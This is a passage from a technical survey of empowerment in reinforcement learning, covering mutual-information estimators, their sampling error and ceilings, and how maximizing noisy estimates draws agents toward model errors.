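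$$H\left[\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_i q_i(Z \mid s')\right] - \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_i H\left[q_i(Z \mid s')\right]$$

where $N_d$ is the number of decoders. If two skills really do end in the same state, two well-trained decoders will both divide their probability equally between them. Both entropies are then 1 bit, and the bonus is 0. If the state is new, one decoder may be sure of the first skill and the other sure of the second. Their average has an entropy of 1 bit while each alone has none, so the bonus is 1 bit. As the agent collects data, the decoders come to agree and the bonus disappears. It fails to appear at all if the decoders happen to extrapolate in the same wrong way.

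In Four Rooms, a simple bonus for rarely visited cells helped about as much as the disagreement bonus, while using several decoders without the disagreement bonus helped only a little. Across 57 Atari games, where counting visits is impractical, the disagreement bonus again increased the number of skills. Random network distillation, a popular general-purpose novelty bonus, did not help, and its best weight was close to zero. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) argues that the first skills to reach a new region use up the disagreement bonus, which leaves no incentive for later skills.

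The bonus guides the agent but is not evidence of control. Strouse and colleagues were right to leave it out of their count of skills, because the sum of reward and bonus is no longer a lower bound.

### When the skill includes its own luck

A fixed action sequence can't respond to events, so it may carry much less information than the agent could send. Suppose a panel has one of the four rotated wirings from the earlier example, and a sign reveals which one only after the agent has started acting. A fixed choice of button again carries 0 bits. A skill such as "read the sign, then light lamp 3" succeeds every time, and four such skills, one for each lamp, carry 2 bits.

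Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) designed variational intrinsic control to let skills react in this way. The explicit version draws a code first and then acts on it, like the methods above. The implicit version needs no codes because it treats the entire trajectory, including all actions and intermediate states, as the skill. Kwon (2020) showed in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* that the implicit version's reward is biased when the world is random.

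A trajectory's probability has two kinds of factors, the agent's choices and the world's responses. The information between the trajectory and the final state $s_f$ therefore has two parts as well:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{p(a_t \mid \tau_t, s_f)}{p(a_t \mid \tau_t)} + \sum_t \log \frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, s_f)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t)}\right]$$

where $\tau_t$ is the trajectory up to time $t$. The original reward contains only the first sum. In a deterministic world the second is zero. In a random one it isn't, and Kwon found that the error accumulates along a trajectory and leads training to a suboptimal result.

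Kwon's correction adds fitted models for the second sum. Kwon states that the result is not a lower bound, because these models appear in both the numerator and the denominator. A separately fitted marginal causes the same problem. Kwon does prove that the estimate differs from the true value by at most the sum of the models' divergences, so it converges to the true value as the models improve.

In small deterministic worlds, the original and corrected versions all reached the maximum, but in random versions of those worlds, only the corrected ones did. In a random grid with 35 rooms, the original failed to reach the distant rooms, while a corrected version that models transitions with mixtures of Gaussians reached every room. When Kwon added a task reward with a large prize in one room, only the corrected version found the best solution.

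The correction is right for the quantity it targets, but that quantity isn't empowerment in the original sense. A trajectory includes its own final state, so once the trajectory is known, nothing about the final state remains uncertain. The information is then simply the entropy of the final state, and that is how Kwon measured it. It makes no difference whether the variety comes from the agent or from chance. The panels, with uniform pressing, show what each part contributes:

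| Panel | First sum (choices) | Second sum (chance) | Corrected total | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

On the random panel, the term missing from the original reward is exactly the part that the agent doesn't control. An agent with the corrected reward would prefer a random panel with 1,000 lamps, for a reward of almost 10 bits, to a working panel with four. By the older definition, an agent using the original version may even be partly right to be reluctant to aim for distant rooms, since chance has more opportunities to decide where a long route ends. The results with a task reward suggest that visiting many different states is useful anyway, but it is a different goal from control. The explicit version avoids confusing the two because the agent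 draws the code before chance acts.

### A decoder for every skill set

The penalty on unfamiliar outcomes arises because one decoder, fitted to the agent's current skills, also scores every alternative skill set. Suppose an agent at the working panel has four codes. Codes 1 and 2 both press button 1, and codes 3 and 4 both press button 2, so the skill set carries 1 bit. The agent then considers a better set, which carries 2 bits because code 2 switches to button 3 and code 4 to button 4.

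The old decoder gives codes 1 and 2 a probability of one half each for lamp 1, and does the same with codes 3 and 4 for lamp 2. It was not trained on the other two lamps, so we assume it gives each code a probability of one quarter there. Codes 1 and 3 then score 1 bit each and codes 2 and 4 score 0. The better skill set therefore averages 0.5 bits, half the score of the one it would replace. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris cite several earlier studies in which skills learned this way changed little from where they started.

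Their remedy, Skillset Empowerment, also gives the decoder a description of the skill set. The decoder becomes $q(z \mid s, \pi, s')$, where $\pi$ denotes the parameters of the policy that defines the skills, and it is trained to match the true posterior of each candidate set. In the example, the decoder for the new set would identify all four codes, and the score would be the correct 2 bits. Levy and colleagues show that the gap can't be larger than with the usual method, because the best decoder for a candidate set is at least as good for that set as one fitted to another. The argument assumes that training finds the best decoder for every candidate, but a real network has to generalize from the candidates it has seen.

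The reward now depends on all the skills together, so ordinary reinforcement learning, which assigns credit to single actions, no longer fits. The method instead treats an entire skill set as one action, tries variations, and moves towards those with higher scores. A policy network can have thousands of parameters, and training a single critic to predict the score from all of them would be impractical, so the method uses a separate critic for each one. It also has to evaluate thousands of candidate policies and needs a simulator to run them in, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on Latent-Predictive Empowerment.

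The need for a simulator brings back the problem of imagined outcomes, because even a decoder that fits each candidate perfectly measures only the information in the simulator that produced those outcomes.

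## Sampling error and ceilings in mutual-information estimates

A decoder has to return a proper probability distribution over actions or skills, which is hard to build when an action is a long sequence of motor commands. Many estimators instead use a critic, a network that takes an action and an outcome and returns a single score, $f(a,s')$. These scores aren't normalized, so the estimator has to estimate the normalization from samples. When empowerment is high, this estimate can have very large sampling errors.

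### Three estimators built on a critic

The critic trains on two kinds of pairs. A genuine pair is an action and the outcome that followed it. A shuffled pair combines an action with the outcome of another trial. The critic learns to score genuine pairs higher, and in doing so it approximates the logarithm of the ratio

$$r(a,s') = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{p(s' \mid s)}$$

which is how many times likelier the outcome is after this action than on average. The mutual information is the average of $\ln r$ over genuine pairs. On the working panel, with all buttons equally likely, $r$ is 4 if the lamp belongs to the button and 0 otherwise, so the information is $\ln 4$ nats, or 2 bits.

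Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive the three best-known estimators from the Barber-Agakov bound. They build a decoder out of the critic by setting $q(a \mid s,s') = \omega(a \mid s)\,e^{f(a,s')}/Z(s')$, where $Z(s')$ is the average of $e^{f}$ over the source. The score is then the average of $f$ over genuine pairs minus the average of $\ln Z(s')$. The estimators differ in how they handle $\ln Z$:

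- Donsker-Varadhan (DV), which the program MINE uses, takes the logarithm after averaging: $\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[e^{f}]$. Its best critic is $\ln r$ plus any constant.
- NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the logarithm with a straight line that never lies below it: $\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[e^{f-1}]$. Its best critic is exactly $1 + \ln r$.
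- InfoNCE compares the true action $a_1$ with $K-1$ others drawn from the source: $\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \frac{e^{f(a_1,s')}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e^{f(a_j,s')}}\big]$. Its best critic is $\ln r$ plus any amount that depends only on the outcome.

With the best critic and unlimited samples, DV and NWJ return the mutual information exactly.

### Why a few rare pairs decide the estimate

DV and NWJ both require the average of an exponential over shuffled pairs, and a few very large values can make up most of that average. For example, a working panel with 22,026 buttons, each with its own lamp, has an empowerment of 10 nats. On average, the lamp matches the button in one of every 22,026 shuffled pairs. The ratio is 22,026 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest, so the true average is 1.

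A batch of 512 shuffled pairs contains no match 97.7 percent of the time. The average is then 0, and NWJ returns 11 nats even with a perfect critic. If the batch contains one match, the average is 43 and NWJ returns −32 nats. Over many batches these values average to the correct 10 nats, but no single batch returns exactly 10.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that high information always causes this problem. The average of $r$ over shuffled pairs is 1, and weighting shuffled pairs by $r$ turns them into genuine ones, so

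$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{sh}}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[r^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[r] - 1 \ \ge\ e^{\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[\ln r]} - 1 = e^{I} - 1$$

The inequality holds because the exponential is convex. With $n$ independent shuffled pairs, the variance of NWJ at its best critic is therefore at least $(e^{I}-1)/n$. The variance equals this bound on panels where every button has its own lamp.

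| Information | Standard deviation of NWJ with $n = 512$, at least | Shuffled pairs needed for 0.1 nats, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.11 nats | 640 |
| 5 nats | 0.54 nats | 14,700 |
| 8.6 nats | 3.3 nats | 543,000 |
| 10 nats | 6.6 nats | 2.2 million |

The largest skill sets that Latent-Predictive Empowerment learned carried 8.6 nats. A worse critic can have a lower variance, but its bound is looser.

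For DV, the theorem covers only the limit of large batches, where $n$ times the variance is again at least $e^{I}-1$. In small batches, sampling error in the average ratio makes the sampled value too high on average, because the logarithm is concave. On the four-button panel, a batch of eight shuffled pairs should contain two matches, but 27 percent of the time it contains exactly one. The average ratio is then 0.5 instead of 1, and DV returns 3 bits on a panel that can carry only 2. Poole and colleagues conclude that DV computed from samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

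### The ceiling of InfoNCE

InfoNCE avoids these swings because the true action is always among the $K$ candidates. The fraction inside its logarithm is $K$ times the probability that the critic assigns to the true action. That probability can't exceed 1, so the estimate can't exceed $\log K$. With eight candidates, the estimate is at most 3 bits, however much control the agent has.

The next table shows the average value of InfoNCE with a perfect critic on panels of different sizes:

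| Buttons | Empowerment | InfoNCE, 8 candidates | InfoNCE, 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.68 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 2.59 bits | 3.98 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 2.99 bits | 8.55 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 3.00 bits | 9.00 bits |

With eight candidates, the two largest panels differ by 0.007 bits instead of 10 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment would have almost no reason to prefer the larger one, and a small error in the critic could reverse the order. Using more candidates helps, but comparing $n$ trials with each other requires $n^2$ scores. For the ceiling just to reach 8.6 nats, a batch needs about 5,400 trials and 29 million scores.

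The estimate is also too low below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that InfoNCE can't reach the true information with any finite number of candidates. (They also give a formula for the most it can reach, which is 1.19 bits for 2 bits of information and four candidates. The formula can't be right in general, because on the four-button panel a perfect critic reaches 1.32 bits.)

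The ceiling can also affect what the critic learns. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, observe that the mutual information between successive video frames grows with the number of objects in the scene. A network that follows only a few objects can already pick the true next frame out of a batch, so it gains little by learning about the others. An empowerment estimate could therefore miss control over the remaining objects. Ozair and colleagues propose replacing mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the outcomes are. The result is no longer in bits, and the user has to choose the distance.

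Methods with a fixed number of skills have a similar ceiling. Garg and colleagues use 50 skills, so no state can score above $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats.

### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

A better formula can't remove these difficulties entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes $N$ independent pairs and returns a number. Suppose that, whatever the distribution behind the pairs, the number is below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99 percent. They prove that if $N$ is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96 percent

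$$\text{guaranteed lower bound} \le 2\ln N + 5 \ \text{nats}$$

With 512 pairs the limit is 17.5 nats, and with a million it is 32.6.

A safe DV estimate from $N$ samples can be at most $\ln N$. An event with probability $1/N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in the samples. If the critic's scores run from 0 to $F$, such an event could contribute $e^{F}/N$ to the average of the exponentials, so a safe estimate must subtract at least $\ln(e^{F}/N) = F - \ln N$. The first term of the estimate is at most $F$, which leaves at most $\ln N$.

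The general proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the outcomes. McAllester and Stratos take any distribution with a very large number of outcomes and construct a smaller one by keeping the most probable outcomes and replacing the rest with a limited number of equally likely ones, for a total of a constant times $N^2$. In $N$ draws, hardly any of the rare outcomes appears twice under either distribution, so the two produce the same pattern of repetitions. The smaller distribution's entropy is at most the logarithm of its number of outcomes. A guaranteed lower bound has to hold for both distributions, so it can't exceed that logarithm.

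For example, suppose an agent presses 100 buttons at random on a panel with a trillion buttons, each with its own lamp. It will almost certainly record 100 different buttons and 100 different lamps, as it would on a panel with a million buttons. If the labels don't indicate how many buttons there are, no method can distinguish the two panels from such a record. The guaranteed lower bound is even smaller than the theorem allows, because a panel with a million buttons that lights one of a million lamps at random on each press would also almost certainly produce such a record. Button and lamp share no information on that panel, so without further assumptions the only guaranteed lower bound is 0.

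A method can return a correct estimate of 60 nats from 128 samples, but the theorem means it can't be guaranteed to be right for every distribution. Assumptions about the channel can remove this limit. For example, the matrix method can establish high empowerment from modest data if the channel really is linear and Gaussian. The theorem also doesn't rule out useful upper bounds.

### Clipping, differences of entropies and anchors

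Most proposed remedies lose the guarantee. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, is DV with the exponentials in its second term clipped to between $e^{-\tau}$ and $e^{\tau}$. The average of the clipped exponentials then has variance at most $(e^{\tau}-e^{-\tau})^2/4n$, whatever the true information. (Song and Ermon print this bound without the square.) In their tests on 20-dimensional variables, clipping reduced the variance to nearly a hundredth of NWJ's, with a similar bias.

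Clipping in SMILE introduces a bias that more samples can't remove. On the panel with 22,026 buttons, a perfect critic gives a ratio of 0 to every mismatched pair. Clipping with $\tau = 1$ raises that ratio to 0.37 and lowers the rare ratio of 22,026 to 2.7. The average ratio becomes 0.37 instead of 1, so SMILE returns 11 nats instead of the correct 10 in practically every batch. With $\tau = 5$, it would return 14.3 nats even with unlimited samples. On a dead panel every ratio is 1, so clipping changes nothing and the estimate is the correct 0. The error therefore varies between states, which matters for an agent that uses the estimate as a reward.

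McAllester and Stratos instead return to the definition of mutual information as $H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$. They train one model to predict outcomes without the action and another to predict them with it, and subtract the second model's average loss from the first's. An average loss doesn't depend on rare exponentials, so if single losses are bounded, its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. They tested the idea on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, with 128 new samples at each training step:

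| True information | DV | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 nats | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 18.4 nats | 10.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 106.3 nats | 62.0 | 50.5 | 4.9 | 104.2 |

Every method was tuned to come as close as possible to the known answer, so the errors would probably be larger in practice. The models in the last column were also Gaussian, but logistic models, which have the wrong shape for these data, did almost as well.

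Each loss is an upper bound on its entropy, but the difference between the two losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The earlier forward score with a separately trained marginal has the same weakness. When McAllester and Stratos applied the method to randomly paired news articles, which should share no information, it returned −2.4 bits.

Ryu and colleagues modify InfoNCE by adding an "anchor", an extra class of examples in which none of the candidates is the true one. To recognize this class, the critic has to learn $r$ exactly, not just up to an unknown factor. Averaging $\ln r$ over genuine pairs gives an estimate that isn't capped at $\log K$. In tests with up to 10 bits of information and batches of 64, where InfoNCE can't exceed 6 bits, this estimate was the closest to the true value for Gaussian data, images of digits and text. However, it is not a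 lower bound. If the critic doubles every ratio, the estimate is 1 bit too high.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks haven't found one estimator that works in every setting. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) tested estimators on pairs of 500-dimensional variables that share information through only 10 hidden dimensions. When the true mutual information was 4 bits, InfoNCE and SMILE both came close to it with a few hundred samples. At 8 bits, InfoNCE stayed near 7 bits, the ceiling for its batches of 128, and SMILE's overestimate grew with the dataset. A version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's internal codes and penalizes complex ones remained accurate.

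The number of hidden dimensions affected the estimates more than the number of visible ones. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. By analogy, empowerment should be easier to estimate when an agent strongly controls a few things than when it slightly influences many.

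They also propose a check for a fixed dataset. The user repeats the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller parts of the data, and plots the results against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, the user extends it to estimate the value for unlimited data, and if they curve, the estimate isn't reliable.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares critics with two other families of estimators. Older methods based on distances between neighboring samples were more accurate than critics in low dimensions and needed much less computation, but were impractical for raw images. Estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, performed best when mutual information was high but needed the most samples. On one test where the true value was 128 nats, a diffusion estimator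 gave about 100. When the researchers transformed each variable to have a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, the estimate fell to 50.

Errors were much smaller when the data was compressed first. On pairs of raw digit images that share 5 nats through their brightness, the error was 2.3 nats for DV and 3.5 for NWJ. On 16-number summaries of photographs that share up to 2.3 nats, every critic-based method was accurate to within 0.03 nats. These results suggest that critics can measure a few nats of empowerment over a compact state, but that larger values, or values computed directly from images, need an independent check.

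### When the samples are imagined

Drawing samples from a learned world model takes only computing time. Collecting the 2.2 million shuffled pairs that NWJ needs at 10 nats would take far too long with a robot, but a program can draw them from the model. The user can therefore make sampling error as small as they like.

Many world models also return the probability $\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)$ of an outcome, which makes the critic unnecessary. Poole and colleagues show that replacing $e^{f}$ in InfoNCE with a known conditional probability gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and that also leaving the true action out of the average in the denominator gives an upper bound.

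The earlier model of the random panel, which is 97 percent sure of one remembered lamp for each button, illustrates what this achieves. With imagined outcomes and uniform pressing, the two bounds are on average:

| Candidates | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.48 bits | 2.34 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.756 bits | 1.760 bits |

The mutual information under the model is 1.758 bits, and the bounds converge on it from above and below, but the agent's real empowerment is 0. Repeating the calculation with new imagined samples would give nearly the same answer each time, because repetition measures only sampling error, not model error.

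The same holds for Garg and colleagues' final estimator, whose learned distributions are Gaussians in a learned code. More samples bring its result closer to the information in those Gaussians, whether or not the Gaussians match the real future. As Garg and colleagues note about earlier estimators, an agent that keeps acting can correct errors in its learned models with fresh data, but an agent with a fixed dataset can't.

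McAllester and Stratos's limit doesn't rise with the number of imagined samples either. If a program fits a model to 1,000 independent trials from one state and then imagines a billion more, its estimate still rests on only 1,000 real trials. Without assumptions about the world, the program can't guarantee more than $2\ln 1{,}000 + 5$, or about 18.8 nats, of real information.

Drawing more imagined samples is thus worthwhile only until the sampling error is small compared with the likely model error. In the earlier grid example, a model with a one-step error of 0.01 could misstate 20-step empowerment by up to 2.66 bits. Reducing the sampling error from 0.1 to 0.01 bits would take about a hundred times as many samples but barely change the possible total error.

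## How maximizing the estimate steers an agent toward its errors

An error in an empowerment estimate does little harm in a state the agent never visits. But an agent that maximizes the estimate prefers states with high scores, and overestimation is one way for a state to get a high score. Errors that are small on average and balanced across the whole environment can therefore be large and positive where the agent ends up.

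### Maximizing over sources, skills and states

The computation contains three nested maximizations. The agent maximizes over source distributions to find the capacity, over skills if it uses them instead of action sequences, and over states when it decides where to go.

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, call a policy capacity-achieving if it is the action distribution that attains a given state's empowerment, and capacity-maximizing if it seeks out states with high empowerment. They computed empowerment exactly in small grid worlds, so estimation errors could not affect either policy. Agents that started from the capacity-maximizing policy then needed the least data to learn to reach goals. Maximizing empowerment can therefore be useful when it is computed exactly, but when it is estimated, both kinds of maximization also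 favor errors that raise the estimate.

The random panel shows the effect of the maximum over sources. If a model memorizes one press of each button, its average estimate is 1.32 bits under a uniform source and 1.41 bits under the best source, although the true value is 0. There is a general reason for this. For any fixed source, mutual information is a convex function of the channel, and a maximum of convex functions is convex too. The capacity of an average channel therefore can't exceed the average of the capacities. If a model's predicted probabilities are right on average over the datasets it might have seen, then

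$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{C}(s)] \ge C(s)$$

Even a model with unbiased predictions therefore tends to overestimate empowerment.

The two levers in the earlier example have identical effects, but their sample means typically differ by about 0.45 cm after ten pulls each, which gives an estimated capacity of 0.04 bits. If there are 100 such levers and the agent trains two skills that each pull one lever, training favors the two levers whose sample means are furthest apart. That gap is about 1.6 cm on average, which raises the estimate to about 0.35 bits even though all the levers have the same effect.

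### The selection effect

The maximum over states usually has the most candidates. Suppose 1,000 states all have 1 bit of real empowerment, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring state therefore reports about

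$$1 + 0.5 \times 3.24 \approx 2.6 \text{ bits}$$

The estimate for the chosen state is too high by about 1.6 bits, although the average error over all states is zero. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. The top score is about 1.8 bits for 10 states, 2.3 for 100 and 3.4 for a million.

If states differ in real empowerment, part of a high estimate reflects that difference. Suppose real empowerment is normally distributed around 3 bits with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the top state's lead over the mean is real. With $\tau = \sigma = 0.5$, the top one of 1,000 states has an estimate of about 5.3 bits and a real empowerment of about 4.1. The estimate is too high, but the agent has still found an unusually good state. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\sigma$ unchanged,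 the top state's estimate is about 4.6 bits and its real empowerment is 3.06, so the agent has gained almost nothing by choosing it.

### Correlated errors and planned routes

Errors in a learned model are rarely independent. Any error that all states share shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which state the agent chooses. With a correlation of 0.75 between any two errors, the average top score in the first example falls from 2.6 to 1.8 bits.

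An error can also affect only a group of neighboring states, for example because the model has smoothed away a wall. If the 1,000 states form 20 regions and the states in each region share a single error, the agent chooses among only 20 errors, and the highest estimate is about 1.9 bits. The overestimate is smaller, but it covers 50 states, so the agent can move around without leaving the overestimated region.

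This matters because an agent usually maximizes a sum of empowerment over time. The next table shows the average error that it collects per step under different ways of moving:

| Way of moving | Average error per step |
|---|---|
| Stay in the top-scoring of 1,000 states | 1.62 bits |
| Move around in the top-scoring of 20 regions | 0.93 bits |
| Go to the best of four new states at each step | 0.51 bits |
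| Follow the best of 1,000 separate routes through 100 states each | 0.16 bits |

All rows except the second assume independent errors. Independent errors largely cancel along a route through many states, but an agent that stays in one state accumulates the same error at every step. An agent that seeks empowerment normally does stay put. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), it stops moving in a static environment once it has found the best state.

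These errors are fixed, so the agent receives the same one whenever it returns to a state. Random noise that is new at each visit behaves differently. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) show that zero-mean noise in the reward leaves the policy gradient of REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, unbiased and only adds variance, which falls as the number of rollouts grows. Sampling error in an empowerment estimate can be similarly harmless if the program draws new samples each time. More rollouts in the same learned model don't remove the model's errors, because they repeat them. An agent that picks each action by comparing fresh noisy estimates can still choose badly, as happened with Jung and colleagues' bicycle.

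*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, a wrong model can almost always mislead a planner. It calls two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If an agent can make small adjustments to its policy in every direction, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

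The main theorem compares two value functions that need not share a reward, so it should cover potential empowerment, where changing the model changes both the predicted route and the reward at each state. But it proves only that some pair of policies is ranked wrongly. The difference between them may be tiny, and a learner may never encounter them.

The paper also gives a horizon within which large reversals are impossible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two models differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation for every state and action, they can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions as long as

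$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be at most 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires reducing the error $\delta$ to 0.0001. This guarantee assumes that both models use the same reward, so it doesn't directly apply to empowerment.

### How an online agent corrects its overestimates

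An agent that keeps learning can benefit from being steered toward its model's errors. It goes to states where the model overstates the agent's control, acts there, and records what happens. Training on the new data lowers the estimate there, and the agent moves on to the state that now has the highest estimate.

Suppose we add a state with 2 bits of real empowerment and a correct estimate to the 1,000 states of the first example. About 23 of the original states have estimates above 2 bits. If one visit fully corrects a state's estimate, the agent visits those 23 and then correctly settles in the added state, without having to check the other 977.

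Now suppose the model scores the 2-bit state at only 0.5 bits. The agent visits the roughly 500 states scored above 1 bit, corrects their scores to 1 bit, and stays in one of them. It never tries the 2-bit state, because that state's score is still lower than the others, so the loop corrects overestimates but not underestimates.

Visiting a state isn't enough to correct its estimate. The agent must also try the actions that the estimate is about, and its acting policy may have no reason to do so, since it earns the reward just by being there. Consider a dead panel that the model takes for a working one, and suppose that the model learns about each button separately:

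| Buttons tried | Outcomes the model predicts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lamps 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | No lamp, or lamps 2, 3 and 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 and 2 | No lamp, or lamps 3 and 4 | 1.58 bits |
| 1, 2 and 3 | No lamp, or lamp 4 | 1 bit |
| All four | No lamp | 0 bits |

The first press proves the model wrong but leaves the estimate unchanged, because "no lamp" still differs from the outcomes predicted for the other buttons. An agent that only presses button 1 would keep its false estimate of 2 bits indefinitely.

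In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues address this through how they collect data. In each episode, one policy moves to a state that it expects to be empowered, and then a second policy runs a randomly chosen skill from there. The skills thus test the estimate in the states that the first policy prefers. When the researchers trained the two policies separately, the skills from the starting state were still meaningful, but the first policy no longer moved Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to the center of the arena, and it did not consistently reach the blocks in a gripper task. Their method has no learned world model, so the data correct the networks that score the skills.

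*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) applies the loop to a world model. It fits a model with a mask showing which variables influence which others, trains a policy to maximize empowerment under that mask, and uses the data the policy collects to improve the mask.

### When the loop fails

Noise slows correction. On a random panel with 100 buttons and 100 lamps, the earlier bias formula implies that the agent needs about 71,000 presses to reduce the average excess to 0.1 bits, even under a uniform source. Until then, the panel may score higher than places where the agent has real but modest control. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defenses, notes that predictions in a random environment can remain uncertain even when the model is well specified. An agent that treats all uncertainty as a sign of missing data will therefore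 keep collecting data in such a place indefinitely.

New data also can't help if the model can't represent them. A deterministic model of the four-button random panel might store only the latest lamp for each button. Each round of presses replaces the stored lamps with another random set, so the estimate still averages 1.41 bits after a million presses. If a model has too few parameters, fitting a corner better after the agent has spent time there may make it fit the open floor worse, and the agent then moves to the new error.

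An agent can visit some states only once or a few times. If a bicycle falls or a robot breaks, the agent learns the result of one action sequence from a state where it may need to test 125. It can start again in simulation, but outside simulation it may never be able to return to that state. If it survives but gets stuck, a corrected estimate comes too late to be useful.

Finally, the loop doesn't exist if the model stays frozen while the policy trains. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. For this reason, World-VLA-Loop, a robot-learning system described in the survey, feeds data from the updated policy back into its video model. Training for long periods between model updates carries the same risk on a smaller scale, since the policy can adapt to an error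 many times before any real outcome contradicts it.

### Deliberate optimism in Jung and colleagues' agent

Jung and colleagues used the correction loop on purpose. Their agent knew nothing about its pendulum at first, and they retrained its Gaussian processes after every ten steps. At each step, the agent took whichever of five torques had the highest score. The score started from the three-step empowerment $c$ of the predicted next state and rose with the uncertainty $u$ of that prediction, which is the sum of its variances:

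$$\tilde{c} = c + \frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\,(\log N_n - c)$$

where $N_n$ is the number of action sequences. With 125 sequences, the maximum $\log N_n$ is 6.97 bits. A state with an estimate of 3 bits keeps that score if its prediction is as certain as possible, gets about 5 bits at half the maximum uncertainty, and gets 6.97 bits at full uncertainty. The agent therefore treats an unknown outcome as if it offered perfect control, and goes to find out.

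The researchers reset the pendulum to its hanging position every 500 steps. For comparison, they used RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also explores by treating unvisited states as attractive. They gave RMAX an explicit cost function for swinging up quickly, and the algorithm divided the state space into a grid.

| Agent | Episodes until behavior settled |
|---|---|
| Empowerment with Gaussian processes | 3 |
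| RMAX, grid spacing 25 | 23 |
| RMAX, grid spacing 50 | 60 |
| RMAX, grid spacing 75 | 117 |
| RMAX, grid spacing 100 | 165 |

The empowerment agent reached the upright region about 250 steps into its first episode, but RMAX took more than ten times as long even with the coarsest grid. Once behavior had settled, RMAX did somewhat better on the cost function, which the empowerment agent didn't use.

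This shows that an agent can start with a poor model, inflate its uncertain scores and still end up with useful behavior. How much of the speed came from the optimism is unclear, because a Gaussian process generalizes from one state to its neighbors, while RMAX has to visit nearly every grid cell with every action and also had to learn the costs. The pendulum also suited the loop because it has only two state variables and smooth dynamics, and the agent can recover from any mistake.

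### Optimism that nobody intended

An estimator can favor uncertain outcomes even without a bonus. In *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, Kobayashi (2026) remarks that modeling errors may lead an agent seeking empowerment to prioritize states where its intervention increases uncertainty. Kobayashi suggests that this could help the agent learn correctly, but doesn't test the remark separately.

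The method in that paper shows one way in which it could happen. A task policy proposes several actions, and the agent favors those with a high learned influence score. One network predicts the next state from the action, with density $p_e$, and another predicts it without the action, with density $p_m$. The score is

$$J = \ln\frac{p_e}{p_m} + \frac{p_m}{p_e} - 1$$

evaluated at the mean of $p_e$. It is never negative. The last two terms cancel on average over outcomes drawn from $p_e$, but they need not cancel at a single outcome.

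Suppose the actions do nothing, so the two networks should agree. The score is 0.19 nats if the first density is mistakenly twice the second, and 0.31 nats if it is mistakenly half. Errors in either direction therefore look like influence, and an agent that takes the top-scoring action picks the one on which the networks disagree most.

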